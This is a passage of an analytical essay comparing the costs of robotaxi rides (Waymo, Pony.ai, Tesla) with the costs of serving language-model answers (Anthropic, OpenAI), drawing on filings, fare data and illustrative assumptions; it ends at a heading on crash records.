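Cleaning still needs people. In Reist (2026), *Cleaning Up Poop*, a Waymo depot worker says human faeces on the back seat was not the nastiest find. Waymo hires outside firms such as Moove to charge, maintain and manage cars, according to Sacra, but the contract prices are private. An hour of depot labour per car per day, at $25, would cost $1.40 a ride. Electricity is probably cheaper. A car that uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, would use about 82 cents' worth over the 8.2 miles driven per California ride.

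The best public evidence on insurance comes from China. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, renewed the cover on its newest cars at a 19% lower premium. Its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), puts this at about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers have a financial reason to price the risk correctly, so this is better evidence than a company's own forecast. But Chinese premiums can't be applied directly to American cities, where injury claims can be very expensive.

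### Remote assistance

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for its 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The agents answer the cars' requests for information, and the driving software can reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them.

Keeping 70 remote assistance agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At an assumed $25 an hour, that costs about 74 cents per ride for 400,000 weekly rides. A safety driver earning the same wage and completing two rides an hour would cost $12.50 per ride. The actual cost of remote assistance may be lower than 74 cents because many of the workers are overseas. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, puts the share at half for Waymo, and Waymo told Congress that it has agents in the Philippines.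 The estimate leaves out other support staff, such as those who take calls about lost phones and wrong charges.

Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Partial data are available from California, where Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the second quarter, when the cars drove fewer empty miles per ride. Hubbard concludes that the need for help grows with miles driven, so a car driving empty to a pickup uses staff time as well as electricity.

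If the whole fleet had stopped at California's rate in February, it would have made about 116 stops an hour, or fewer than two for each agent on duty. Either the agents have a lot of spare time or they also handle many requests that California doesn't count as stops. The second seems more likely, in which case the stop count understates how often cars need help. Either way, labour costs depend on the number of agents on duty, which is small.

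Remote assistance could cost more if Waymo had to move the overseas jobs to the United States. Markey's office objects to the longer communication delay and to agents without a US driving licence. But even if all 70 agents earned $50 an hour, remote assistance would cost only about $1.50 a ride, so it matters more for safety than for the fare.

### Opening a city

Before a city produces any revenue, Waymo has to map its streets, test cars there, find a depot, hire or contract staff and get whatever permits the state requires. None of the companies says what this costs. If this preparation cost $20 million and the city started with 200 cars at the present rate of use, it would add about $15 to the cost of each ride in the first year, or $3 if spread over five years.

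This expense falls between the fixed and marginal costs in the formula F / N + c, because it rises when Waymo enters a new city such as Denver but not with each additional ride in Phoenix. Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* describes Waymo as a capital-intensive fleet business that grows city by city. In California, Waymo's latest filing covers 18 counties, up from five, but Waymo has said it will move into the new areas slowly. The cars that prepare those areas carry no passengers, so the cost of empty miles may already include part of this expense.

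In Austin and Atlanta, riders can book a Waymo only through Uber. Waymo therefore doesn't have to find customers itself, but it presumably gives up part of the fare. Sacra reports that Waymo plans to offer rides there through its own app from January 2028.

### Fares and revenue

The best published fare data come from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. It analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The average fare was $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026). On trips of 2.7 to 5.8 miles, a range that includes Waymo's average trip in California, Waymo cost 2% more than Uber.

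Waymo once charged 30% to 40% more than its rivals. Sherwood News' *Tesla’s Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* attributes the narrower gap to Waymo cutting its prices and Uber and Lyft raising theirs. So far, removing the driver has only brought Waymo's price down to roughly the market price. That price is weak evidence of its costs, because a company with too few cars to meet demand has no reason to charge less than its competitors.

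Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $284 million at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026. The later estimate is fairly plausible because, at 400,000 rides a week, it implies $17.07 a ride, about 13% below Obi's average. San Francisco's high prices could explain part of the gap, and discounts or Uber's share of fares could explain the rest.

Sacra's earlier estimate of $284 million is harder to believe. Sacra also gives 450,000 rides a week for December 2025, which would put revenue at only about $12 a ride. *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), from Waymo, reports 15 million rides in all of 2025, which would have brought in $295 million at Obi's average fare. The $284 million therefore looks more like total revenue for 2025 than the annualized rate at the end of the year. If so, Waymo's revenue was growing more slowly in early 2026 than Sacra's two estimates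 suggest.

At 500,000 rides a week and $17 to $20 a ride, Waymo would now take in roughly $440 million to $510 million a year in revenue. Three months of that would be about a third of the $372 million that Alphabet's Other Bets division took in during the third quarter. Much of the rest comes from GFiber, an internet provider.

### Adding up the items

The table combines these items for a $125,000 Ojai in California. One cost column is for 18 rides a day, about the current average, and the other is for nine.

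| Item | Where the figure comes from | Cost per ride at 18 a day | Cost per ride at 9 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, over five years | Price estimated by Morgan Stanley; life assumed | $3.85 | $7.70 |
| Loan margin of 5.25% on the price | Reported terms of Waymo's 2026 loan | $1.01 | $2.02 |
| Depot space and chargers, $1,000 a month | Assumed | $1.85 | $3.70 |
| Depot labour, one hour a day | Assumed | $1.40 | $2.80 |
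| Insurance, $8,000 a year | Assumed | $1.23 | $2.46 |
| Electricity | Miles from California; use and price assumed | $0.82 | $0.82 |
| Tyres and repairs, 10 cents a mile | Miles from California; rate assumed | $0.82 | $0.82 |
| Remote assistance | Staffing disclosed by Waymo; wage assumed | $0.74 | $0.74 |
| Total | | $11.72 | $21.06 |

The total is not a reliable estimate of Waymo's costs, because too many of the figures are assumptions and it leaves out customer support, payment fees, launches in new cities and all engineering. It does show that profit per ride depends more on the number of rides a day than on costs other than the car and its loan. At 18 rides a day, the total is about $8 below the average fare in Obi's data. If every item except the car and its loan cost twice as much, the total would be $18.58, still just under the fare. At 9 rides a day, each ride loses money even under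 the original assumptions.

Utilisation therefore matters more than any one item on the list. A company could get the driving hardware free and still lose money if its cars stood idle most of the day. Idle time is hard to avoid because demand peaks at certain times of day, though Waymo can charge more at those times.

The increase in California's empty miles, 1.5 per ride, adds about 40 cents per ride in electricity, wear and remote assistance, which is manageable. If the cars are empty because Waymo has more of them than riders need, depreciation, depot and insurance costs per ride also rise, and those are much larger. Rides per car per day fell only from about 19 to 18, which suggests that this hasn't yet happened on a large scale.

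If the assumptions are roughly right, a robotaxi ride has a marginal cost of several dollars, and no software update will bring that near zero. But a product with a high marginal cost can still spread as long as customers pay more than that, so Patel's argument about marginal cost needs qualifying. The constraint is how much a company must spend before it can sell more rides. At 125 rides per car per week, another 100,000 weekly rides require 800 more cars. At Morgan Stanley's price, those cars cost $100 million, and the company also needs places to park and charge them.

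### Alphabet's losses and Waymo's lenders

Waymo can probably cover the direct cost of many rides and still lose a lot of money. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, part of its annual report, lists a 2025 operating loss of $7.515 billion for Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, up from $4.444 billion in 2024. The division's revenue fell slightly, to $1.537 billion, even though Waymo more than tripled its rides.

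Part of the 2025 loss was an accounting effect of Waymo employees' stock awards, which become more expensive for the company when its valuation rises. Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion employee compensation charge for the fourth quarter, which S&P Global (2026) connects to the higher valuation in Waymo's investment round. Without the charge, Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, would have lost about $5.4 billion. It lost more than that in the first nine months of 2026, about $5.95 billion. FutureSearch's *What will Alphabet report as Other Bets segment operating loss* gives losses of $2.100 billion and $1.799 billion for the first two quarters, and the third-quarter loss was $2.05 billion.

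At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo gave about 6.5 million rides in the third quarter, so the division lost about $315 per ride. That overstates Waymo's loss, since the division contains other businesses. But even if Waymo caused only half of it, the loss would be about $158 per ride, eight times the average fare. Cars, cleaners and electricity can't plausibly cost that much, so most of Waymo's share must come from engineering, testing, new cities and management.

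Those expenses are mostly part of F in the formula, and companies usually cover a large F by spreading it over a large N. If Waymo spent $1 billion a quarter on them and kept $8 from each ride after direct costs, it would need about 9.6 million rides a week to break even, 19 times as many as now. At the current number of rides per car, that would take about 77,000 cars, which would cost $9.6 billion at $125,000 each. A robotaxi company therefore has high fixed costs, as a software company does, but it has to buy a fleet before it can spread them over enough customers.

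So far, Alphabet has mostly paid for this. Waymo announced a $16 billion investment round in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet's filing shows that it provided the "significant majority" of the money, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) mentions a reported contribution of $13 billion. The outside investors' participation is evidence of confidence in Waymo, but by that figure they supplied only about $3 billion, less than a fifth of the round.

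The $5 billion loan in October, Waymo's first, is a somewhat better test because the lenders earn only interest, however well Waymo does. Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street were among the investors that led it. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, reports that Waymo first sought a little over $3 billion and that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. On the full loan, that margin costs about $260 million a year, well over half of what Waymo probably earns from fares now.

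Octus' *Driverless Taxi Service Waymo Seeking Up to $3B From Private Lenders*, an early report on the loan, describes Waymo as having negative EBITDA, meaning it loses money even before interest, taxes and depreciation. Depreciation includes the wear on the cars, so their price cannot be the only reason for the losses. Octus also reports that the lenders were reassured by Waymo's intellectual property and the large sums its shareholders had already invested. The lenders may be relying on Alphabet's wealth as much as on the profit from rides.

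Waymo reportedly plans to add 16,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would cost $2 billion at Morgan Stanley's price per car. That would leave $3 billion of the loan for depots, new cities and operating losses. A lack of money for vehicles is therefore unlikely to hold Waymo back in the next year, though it has to repay the loan whether or not people ride in the new cars.

### Positive unit economics in China

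*Unit economics* means the revenue and costs of one unit of a business, such as one car. Pony.ai has reported that its newest cars reached positive unit economics in Guangzhou and then in Shenzhen. Cheaper equipment helped, as the parts for its latest driving system cost 70% less than the previous generation's, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. The calculation leaves out research at head office, the cost of starting in a new city, and expansion abroad, according to the same article.

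With those exclusions, the result can help decide whether to add another car in Guangzhou, but it is a poor guide to whether the company can cover its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai had revenue of $44.57 million and a gross profit of $7.91 million (a 17.8% margin). Its operating expenses were $76.64 million, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Research and development accounted for $60 million of that, but the gross profit would not have covered even the other $16.58 million, for sales and administration. At the same gross margin, Pony.ai would need almost ten times its present revenue to cover these expenses.

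Pony.ai's headline loss makes its operations look worse than they were. Its net loss more than doubled to $136 million, but $77 million of that came from a fall in the value of securities it held. The operating loss narrowed slightly, from $69.7 million to $68.7 million, while revenue grew by 75%, as one would expect from a growing business with large fixed costs. At this pace, though, it would take a long time to break even. The company also used $78 million in cash during the quarter, including spending on equipment.

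Pony.ai's quarterly robotaxi revenue was $17.76 million, 165% more than a year earlier. That total combines fares with revenue from delivering vehicles to partners, and Pony.ai doesn't report the two separately. Its finance chief said fare revenue alone grew by almost 400%, but didn't give the starting amount. Divided among the 2,768 robotaxis in the fleet at the end of September, the total comes to about $70 per car per day, including vehicle sales. A Waymo car giving 18 rides a day at Obi's average fare would bring in about $350. The comparison suggests that a company can call its unit economics positive even when each car brings in little revenue. It doesn't show that Pony.ai's cars are less profitable than Waymo's, because Chinese fares and wages are much lower and some of Pony.ai's cars may be new or in partners' hands.

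Under Pony.ai's shared-fleet model, other companies now buy the robotaxis and put them into service, and Pony.ai collects a licence fee for as long as the cars run, as 杨 (2026) explains in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. Uber and others have committed to more than 4,000 vehicles in total. This makes Pony.ai's business look more like software, with a fee for each copy and less capital expenditure. But partners still have to earn back the price of the cars, so the model shifts risk to them without making a ride cheaper. 虎嗅网 points out that Pony.ai's growth then depends on whether partners buy more vehicles.

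Its Chinese competitors provide less useful data on the cost of a ride. WeRide had a fleet of over 1,800 vehicles at the end of July and operated in more than 60 cities. Its revenue grew by 88% to 322 million yuan in the third quarter, but the company was still losing money, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). That revenue includes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, so dividing it by the fleet size wouldn't give the revenue per robotaxi. Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, but the number of cities doesn't show whether fares cover the cost of rides in any of them.

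### Tesla's cheaper car

Tesla has tried to avoid much of the expense by using cars it already mass-produces, with cameras and no lidar. In Obi's study, its average fare was $8.17, less than half of Waymo's. According to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), Tesla was probably subsidising the rides to win customers, though its cars may also be cheaper to run.

The fare can't have covered the costs at that time, because the cars still carried a human safety driver (Obi, 2026). Even at three rides an hour, a wage of $25 an hour would come to about $8.33 per ride, slightly more than the fare.

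If a Tesla costs $40,000 to build and gives as many rides as a $125,000 Ojai, its depreciation is $1.23 a ride, $2.62 less than the Ojai's. But a safety driver costs $12.50 a ride, almost five times that saving. Until Tesla can remove the driver, its rides are more expensive to provide than Waymo's, whatever its sensors cost. Once it can, its cheaper cars could become a serious advantage.

In early 2026, Tesla had about 170 cars in the Bay Area, according to Sherwood News, though Elon Musk had promised 1,000 by the end of 2025. All of them needed a person on board, and one analyst told Axios that the permits for driverless service might take until 2027. Tesla also had a limited service in Austin, Texas. Tesla told Senator Ed Markey's office that its remote staff are allowed to drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which gives them a larger role than Waymo's remote staff. Handling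 difficult situations this way could require more staff per car, but Tesla has not disclosed how often they do it.

In August 2026, Waymo called the idea of gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit", arguing that this cheaper approach won't work. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) reads the remark as aimed at Tesla. Waymo has an interest in dismissing the cheaper approach because it has paid for expensive equipment. It has spent more on each car to remove the driver sooner, while Tesla has kept its cars cheap and continued to pay drivers.

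## What company accounts show about the cost of serving a language model

By the estimate above, a Waymo ride costs roughly $12, most of it for the car and the space and staff that keep it running. The equivalent expense for a chatbot's answer is a few seconds on a group of chips shared with other users. That expense depends on the model's size, how much text it reads and writes, and how many people share the chips. As before, figures without a named source are invented.

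### What the chips are doing

A model reads a whole prompt in one pass but needs a new pass for every token it writes. For each pass, the chips fetch the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so a server generating text for one person leaves most of its computing power idle. This is the main reason the tokens a model writes cost more than the tokens it reads.

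Batching fills the idle time by serving many users in each pass. A server that rents for $20 an hour might hold a model with 200 billion parameters at one byte each. If its memory delivers 20,000 gigabytes a second, reading the whole model for one pass takes a hundredth of a second. A single user gets 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour, at about $56 per million tokens. With 100 users in the batch, each pass produces 100 tokens, and the cost falls to about 56 cents per million.

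In practice, the saving is smaller because the server also has to read a record of each conversation on every pass. It keeps these records so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. If each of the 100 conversations has a 2-gigabyte record, the records together are as large as the model, so each pass takes twice as long and a million tokens cost $1.11. A long document therefore adds to the cost when the model first reads it and again with every token the model writes afterwards. Each user also waits longer as the batch grows, and eventually the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

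A model with twice as many parameters takes about twice as long per pass on the same server. Many developers design models to use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the provider still needs enough memory for all of them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At one byte each, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes, so a provider has to link many chips together to serve even one customer.

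Utilisation matters at least as much for a server as for a car. A provider with 10 users per server instead of 100 pays up to ten times as much per token, so companies with a lot of traffic have an advantage.

Reasoning also raises the cost, because many models write out long workings before they answer. A model may write 5,500 tokens to give a user a 500-token answer. Agents add further cost because they reread their instructions, files and earlier results in every round.

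### What one answer sells for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra. Sonnet 5.5, a faster model, costs half as much, and Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much. At the Opus rates, three hypothetical requests would cost the following.

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
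|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a contract | 4,000 | 500 | 2.6 cents |
| The same question, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 4,000 | 5,500 | 12.6 cents |
| A coding task for an agent, in 60 rounds | 3 million | 60,000 | $13.20 |

The agent's task costs about 500 times as much as the simple question, and nearly as much as a taxi ride. Anthropic's discount for reused text would lower that cost, because most of what an agent reads in each round is text it has read before. If nine tenths of what it reads qualified for a 90% discount, the task would cost $3.48.

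These prices can differ from what it costs to serve the model. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or far above it if they have no alternative. Subscription prices are tied even less closely to cost, because the fee doesn't change with use. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, which at the Opus rates would buy about 770 of the contract questions but fewer than six of the discounted agent tasks. A provider can make money on subscribers who ask contract questions and lose money on those who run many agent tasks, which is one reason it limits how much each plan includes.

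### Anthropic's gross margin

Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. It published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results on November 2. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but they are better evidence than a leak or an analyst's estimate because a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks lawsuits and penalties.

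Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of serving customers, at $2.4 billion. That gives a gross margin of about 85%, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If every product had that margin, the 2.6-cent answer would cost Anthropic about 0.4 cents and the $13.20 task about $2, but margins probably differ a great deal between models and between customers.

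The earlier estimate found that about 40% of a Waymo fare is left after direct costs, assuming 18 rides a day at Obi's average fare. Pony.ai reported a gross margin of 17.8% for its whole business. Anthropic's margin is much higher than either, and it already reflects the price of the chips that serve customers, because Anthropic rents most of its chips and the rent has to cover what the owner paid for them.

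The 85% margin depends on which costs Anthropic counts as direct. Its total expense for compute (chip time and the equipment behind it) was $8.945 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At least $6.5 billion of that falls outside the cost of revenue, and most of it presumably went on training and research. Some of it arguably belongs with the cost of serving customers, for example if it includes answers to people who pay nothing. But even if Anthropic counted the entire $8.945 billion as direct costs, it would still keep about 45% of its revenue. The real margin must therefore lie between 45% and 85%, unless other direct costs are large.

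Kahn also says Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That description can't be right, because $9.7 billion is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. The figure more likely includes researchers' pay. If so, Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on developing models and 15 cents on serving them.

Very little of this was capital expenditure. In the first half, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and the company spent $482 million on equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That equipment spending was 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). By that rough measure, it has used about $10 billion of investors' money since it began in 2021. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which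 includes Waymo, lost $7.5 billion in 2025 alone.

Anthropic also reported a first-half loss of more than $80 billion, but nearly all of it came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As the company's value rose, accounting rules required it to record the notes' higher value as a loss, though no cash left the company. The loss therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of serving an answer.

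### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic encourages investors to look at revenue divided by total compute expense. This ratio changed quickly over four quarters. The table's amounts for the first two quarters are approximate because they come from subtracting later periods from published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 0.7 |
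| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

These ratios are not gross margins. A ratio of 2.08 means that compute used up 48% of revenue, but it does not imply a gross margin of 52%. The compute expense includes chips that are training next year's model, and the company would not save that money by turning away a customer. A company could therefore raise its ratio by cancelling a training run, without making any answer cheaper to serve. The ratio also leaves out direct costs other than compute, such as customer support.

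The ratio is more useful for judging whether the whole business can pay for its computing. In late 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.45 on compute for each dollar of revenue. By the spring of 2026, it was spending 48 cents. Revenue grew almost sixfold in that time while compute spending less than doubled, as one would expect when a large fixed cost is spread over a rapidly growing number of uses.

Then the ratio fell. Anthropic had rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. According to the amended prospectus, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, but Anthropic didn't disclose how much more. If the short-term compute had cost a third less, the ratio would have stayed at about 2.08, so a price difference that large could explain the whole decline.

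The figures also suggest that rapid growth is expensive. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, or $1.25 of new revenue for each new dollar of compute. Some of the new compute was used for research, so this is not the marginal cost of serving customers. But the ratio is much lower than the average, and Anthropic was short of capacity at the time.

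This expensive compute was only part of the reason for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million, although headlines attributed the loss to it. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### OpenAI and the cost of free users

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, or about $2.60 in costs for each dollar of revenue. The total includes research, training and staff as well as inference, so it doesn't show how much it costs to answer a query. The figures are also a year old. Anthropic's ratio tripled in the six months after 2025 ended, and OpenAI's finances may have changed as much, in either direction.

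The two companies also have very different customers. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. About 11,900 large customers accounted for 74% of its revenue over the previous twelve months. By contrast, only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pays for a subscription.

Even very cheap answers add up across a billion users. If a free user asks ten questions a day and each answer costs a fifth of a cent, the user costs 60 cents a month, and 1.1 billion such users would cost about $7.9 billion a year. To pay for them, a company needs subscribers, advertising or investors. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free tier and its Go plan. Waymo could not plausibly give free rides to a billion people, because at $12 a ride, even one ride each would cost $12 billion.

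So a low marginal cost let OpenAI reach a very large number of people before most of them paid anything. Anthropic's accounts are evidence that companies will pay well above the cost of inference for coding and office work, but not that a mostly free chatbot can cover its costs.

In practice, the fixed cost F in the formula F / N + c keeps rising, because a developer that stops training new models soon loses customers to one that continues. The formula treated F as a single sum that growth makes easier to cover. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. Much of this spending goes to serving customers, but neither company can train one model and rely on its revenue for a decade.

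### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Providers have been cutting their prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic estimated price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Sacra describes OpenAI's cuts as aggressive. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure to cut prices because a firm that only serves them doesn't have to recover the cost of training them.

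Anthropic's prospectus gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers the company already had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Since prices fell over the same period, their token use probably grew by even more. The figure doesn't show how much of the growth in spending came from longer tasks, more tasks or moves to more expensive models. But agents can use a lot of tokens. Sacra describes a September 2026 search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At Opus 5.5's list prices, those tokens would cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many the agents read and how many they wrote.

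If the price per token falls by two thirds but a typical task comes to need ten times as many tokens, the price of the task more than triples. A falling token price is therefore not enough to conclude that AI work will soon cost nothing. The cost of serving customers can also rise without any new users. A new chatbot user may cost cents a month, while an existing customer who hands over a department's paperwork to agents may cost thousands of dollars.

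The task may still be worth its cost. At $60 an hour, $13.20 buys about 13 minutes of a programmer's time, so the agent in the example pays for itself if it saves 15 minutes of work after subtracting the time spent checking its output. Metered prices also protect the provider, because a customer who uses ten times as many tokens pays about ten times as much. The marginal cost of LLM products is rising for the most demanding uses, but so far revenue from those uses seems to be rising with it.

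### Whose equipment is it?

Anthropic looks like an ordinary software company, with an 85% gross margin and hardly any capital expenditure, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX bought the chips. They own data centres, carry the equipment on their books and charge Anthropic for using it. A robotaxi company could report equally low capital expenditure by renting every car. On this view, Patel's contrast between software copies and car fleets depends partly on whose books the equipment is on, and LLM products are a capital-heavy business too.

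The contracts support that objection. Tully counted seven, worth $630 billion in total, and 70% of that value is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would owe roughly $441 billion whether or not it used the capacity. The total has since grown to $900.9 billion in the final prospectus, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Sacra reports that about half of the slightly lower total in the November 2 amendment is due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

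At its third-quarter level, Anthropic's revenue would total $67.8 billion over a year. That is less than the company has promised to spend on compute and infrastructure in the next twelve months, so without growth, sales wouldn't cover that spending, let alone staff. Anthropic has good reason to expect growth, since revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. But it has signed contracts for the costs, while customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases at the end of September. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that Anthropic is offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

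The two products can be roughly compared by how much equipment each needs per dollar of yearly revenue. If a supplier rents out equipment for five years and 60% of the rent pays for the equipment, each dollar of yearly rent covers $3 of equipment. The rest of the rent covers power, staff, interest and profit. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about $1.75 of equipment per dollar of yearly revenue. A $125,000 Waymo car earns about $128,000 a year at Obi's average fare, or about $1 of car per dollar of yearly revenue.

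By this measure, Anthropic needs more capital than Waymo. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in some ways, because the robotaxi figure leaves out depots and the data centres where Waymo trains its software, and because expensive short-term rentals inflate the $1.75. Anthropic needs at most about 44 cents per dollar of revenue for the equipment that serves customers, under the same assumption. Research and training account for the rest of the $1.75, and competition makes that spending hard to avoid.

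The objection is therefore right about capital, but it doesn't refute the claim about marginal cost, because the 15 cents already includes rent on the chips that serve customers. It does change our understanding of who bears the risk. A European Central Bank review cited by EconoTimes puts big technology firms' off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, and warns that these can have economic effects similar to debt.

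Anthropic is also starting to lease and buy more computing equipment itself. In its Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Tully adds that Anthropic will in some cases buy the chips and equip the centres, and that such equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic's capital expenditure will therefore probably rise above 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

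A lack of money is not holding Anthropic back at present. In November it sold shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering came to about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. A further $26 billion came from a private sale to firms that include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. These firms also sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence than an outsider's would be. The same is true of Alphabet's investment in Waymo.

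### Can idle chips find other work?

Defenders of Patel's view can reply that a chip is less of a financial risk to own or rent than a robotaxi, because many users share it, its owner can use it for other work, and another company may want to rent it.

The technical part of this reply is sound. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work over several kinds of chip and several cloud providers, and Forlini reports that this took years of investment. Because most of its compute doesn't serve paying customers, the company can probably also move some capacity from research to customers on a busy day and back at night.

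There is also evidence for renting. SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic, a competitor in AI, with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term rentals show that a company can find a lot of capacity within months if it accepts the price. Short-term compute costs more than compute under long contracts, so a company with a surplus today could perhaps rent it out for more than it pays, if its contracts allow subletting.

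That is true while demand exceeds supply. If one AI company loses customers to another, the winner will want the loser's chips. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, all the companies will have spare capacity at once, and rental prices will drop just when they most need the income. Waymo has a similar problem if demand for taxi rides falls broadly, but a slump in one city doesn't affect the others. AI companies' risks are more closely connected because they sell into one world market with largely the same chips.

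Another weakness of the reply is that moving work between chips does not reduce the rent. A 30% fall in sales would hurt both businesses about equally. On third-quarter figures, the money Anthropic has left after paying for compute would fall 72%, from $7.1 billion to $2.0 billion, if its compute bill stayed the same. A Waymo car giving 30% fewer rides would earn about $50 a day after the costs estimated earlier, down 65% from $143.

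That result depends heavily on contracts. If Anthropic could immediately cancel 30% of its compute, in line with the cancellable share that Tully found, the money left over would fall by only 30%. Waymo can't cancel cars it has already bought, though it could sell them or stop buying more. An LLM provider can therefore expand faster than a robotaxi company and, if its contracts allow cancellation, shrink faster too. Anthropic has given up much of its ability to shrink quickly to secure cheaper capacity for the years ahead.

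### The two products side by side

The table uses Anthropic and Waymo as examples, with the assumptions given above and in the earlier estimate of a ride's cost. The figures for ChatGPT or Apollo Go might be different.

| | LLM product (Anthropic) | Robotaxi (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | About 0.4 cents for a short answer and $2 for a long agent task, at an 85% margin | About $2.40 a ride while cars have idle time; about $12 once each new ride needs more cars |
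| Capital per dollar of yearly revenue | About $1.75 of equipment, of which at most 44 cents serves customers | About $1 for cars, plus depots |
| Who owns the equipment | Mostly cloud companies and SpaceX; Anthropic is starting to lease and buy its own | Waymo, with money from Alphabet, other investors and lenders |
| Utilisation | No published figure; one server can handle many users at once | About 18 rides per car per day; 52% of California miles with a rider |
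| Time to add capacity | Months at a high price; years for the cheapest long-term contracts | Weeks to prepare a finished car; longer for factories, depots and permits |
| If demand falls | Chips can do other work, but most of the rent is still due | Cars stand idle or move to another city with a depot and a permit |

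## What crash records and error tests show about tolerance for mistakes

A $12 robotaxi ride or a half-cent chatbot answer isn't worth buying if it goes wrong too often. Under the tolerable-error formula above, the acceptable error rate depends mostly on the damage each mistake does, so a robotaxi has to meet a far stricter standard than a chatbot. US robotaxi companies must report their crashes, and several years of records now show how well their cars meet that standard. The evidence on LLM products comes mainly from tests, along with some lawsuits and accidents.

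### Counting crashes fairly

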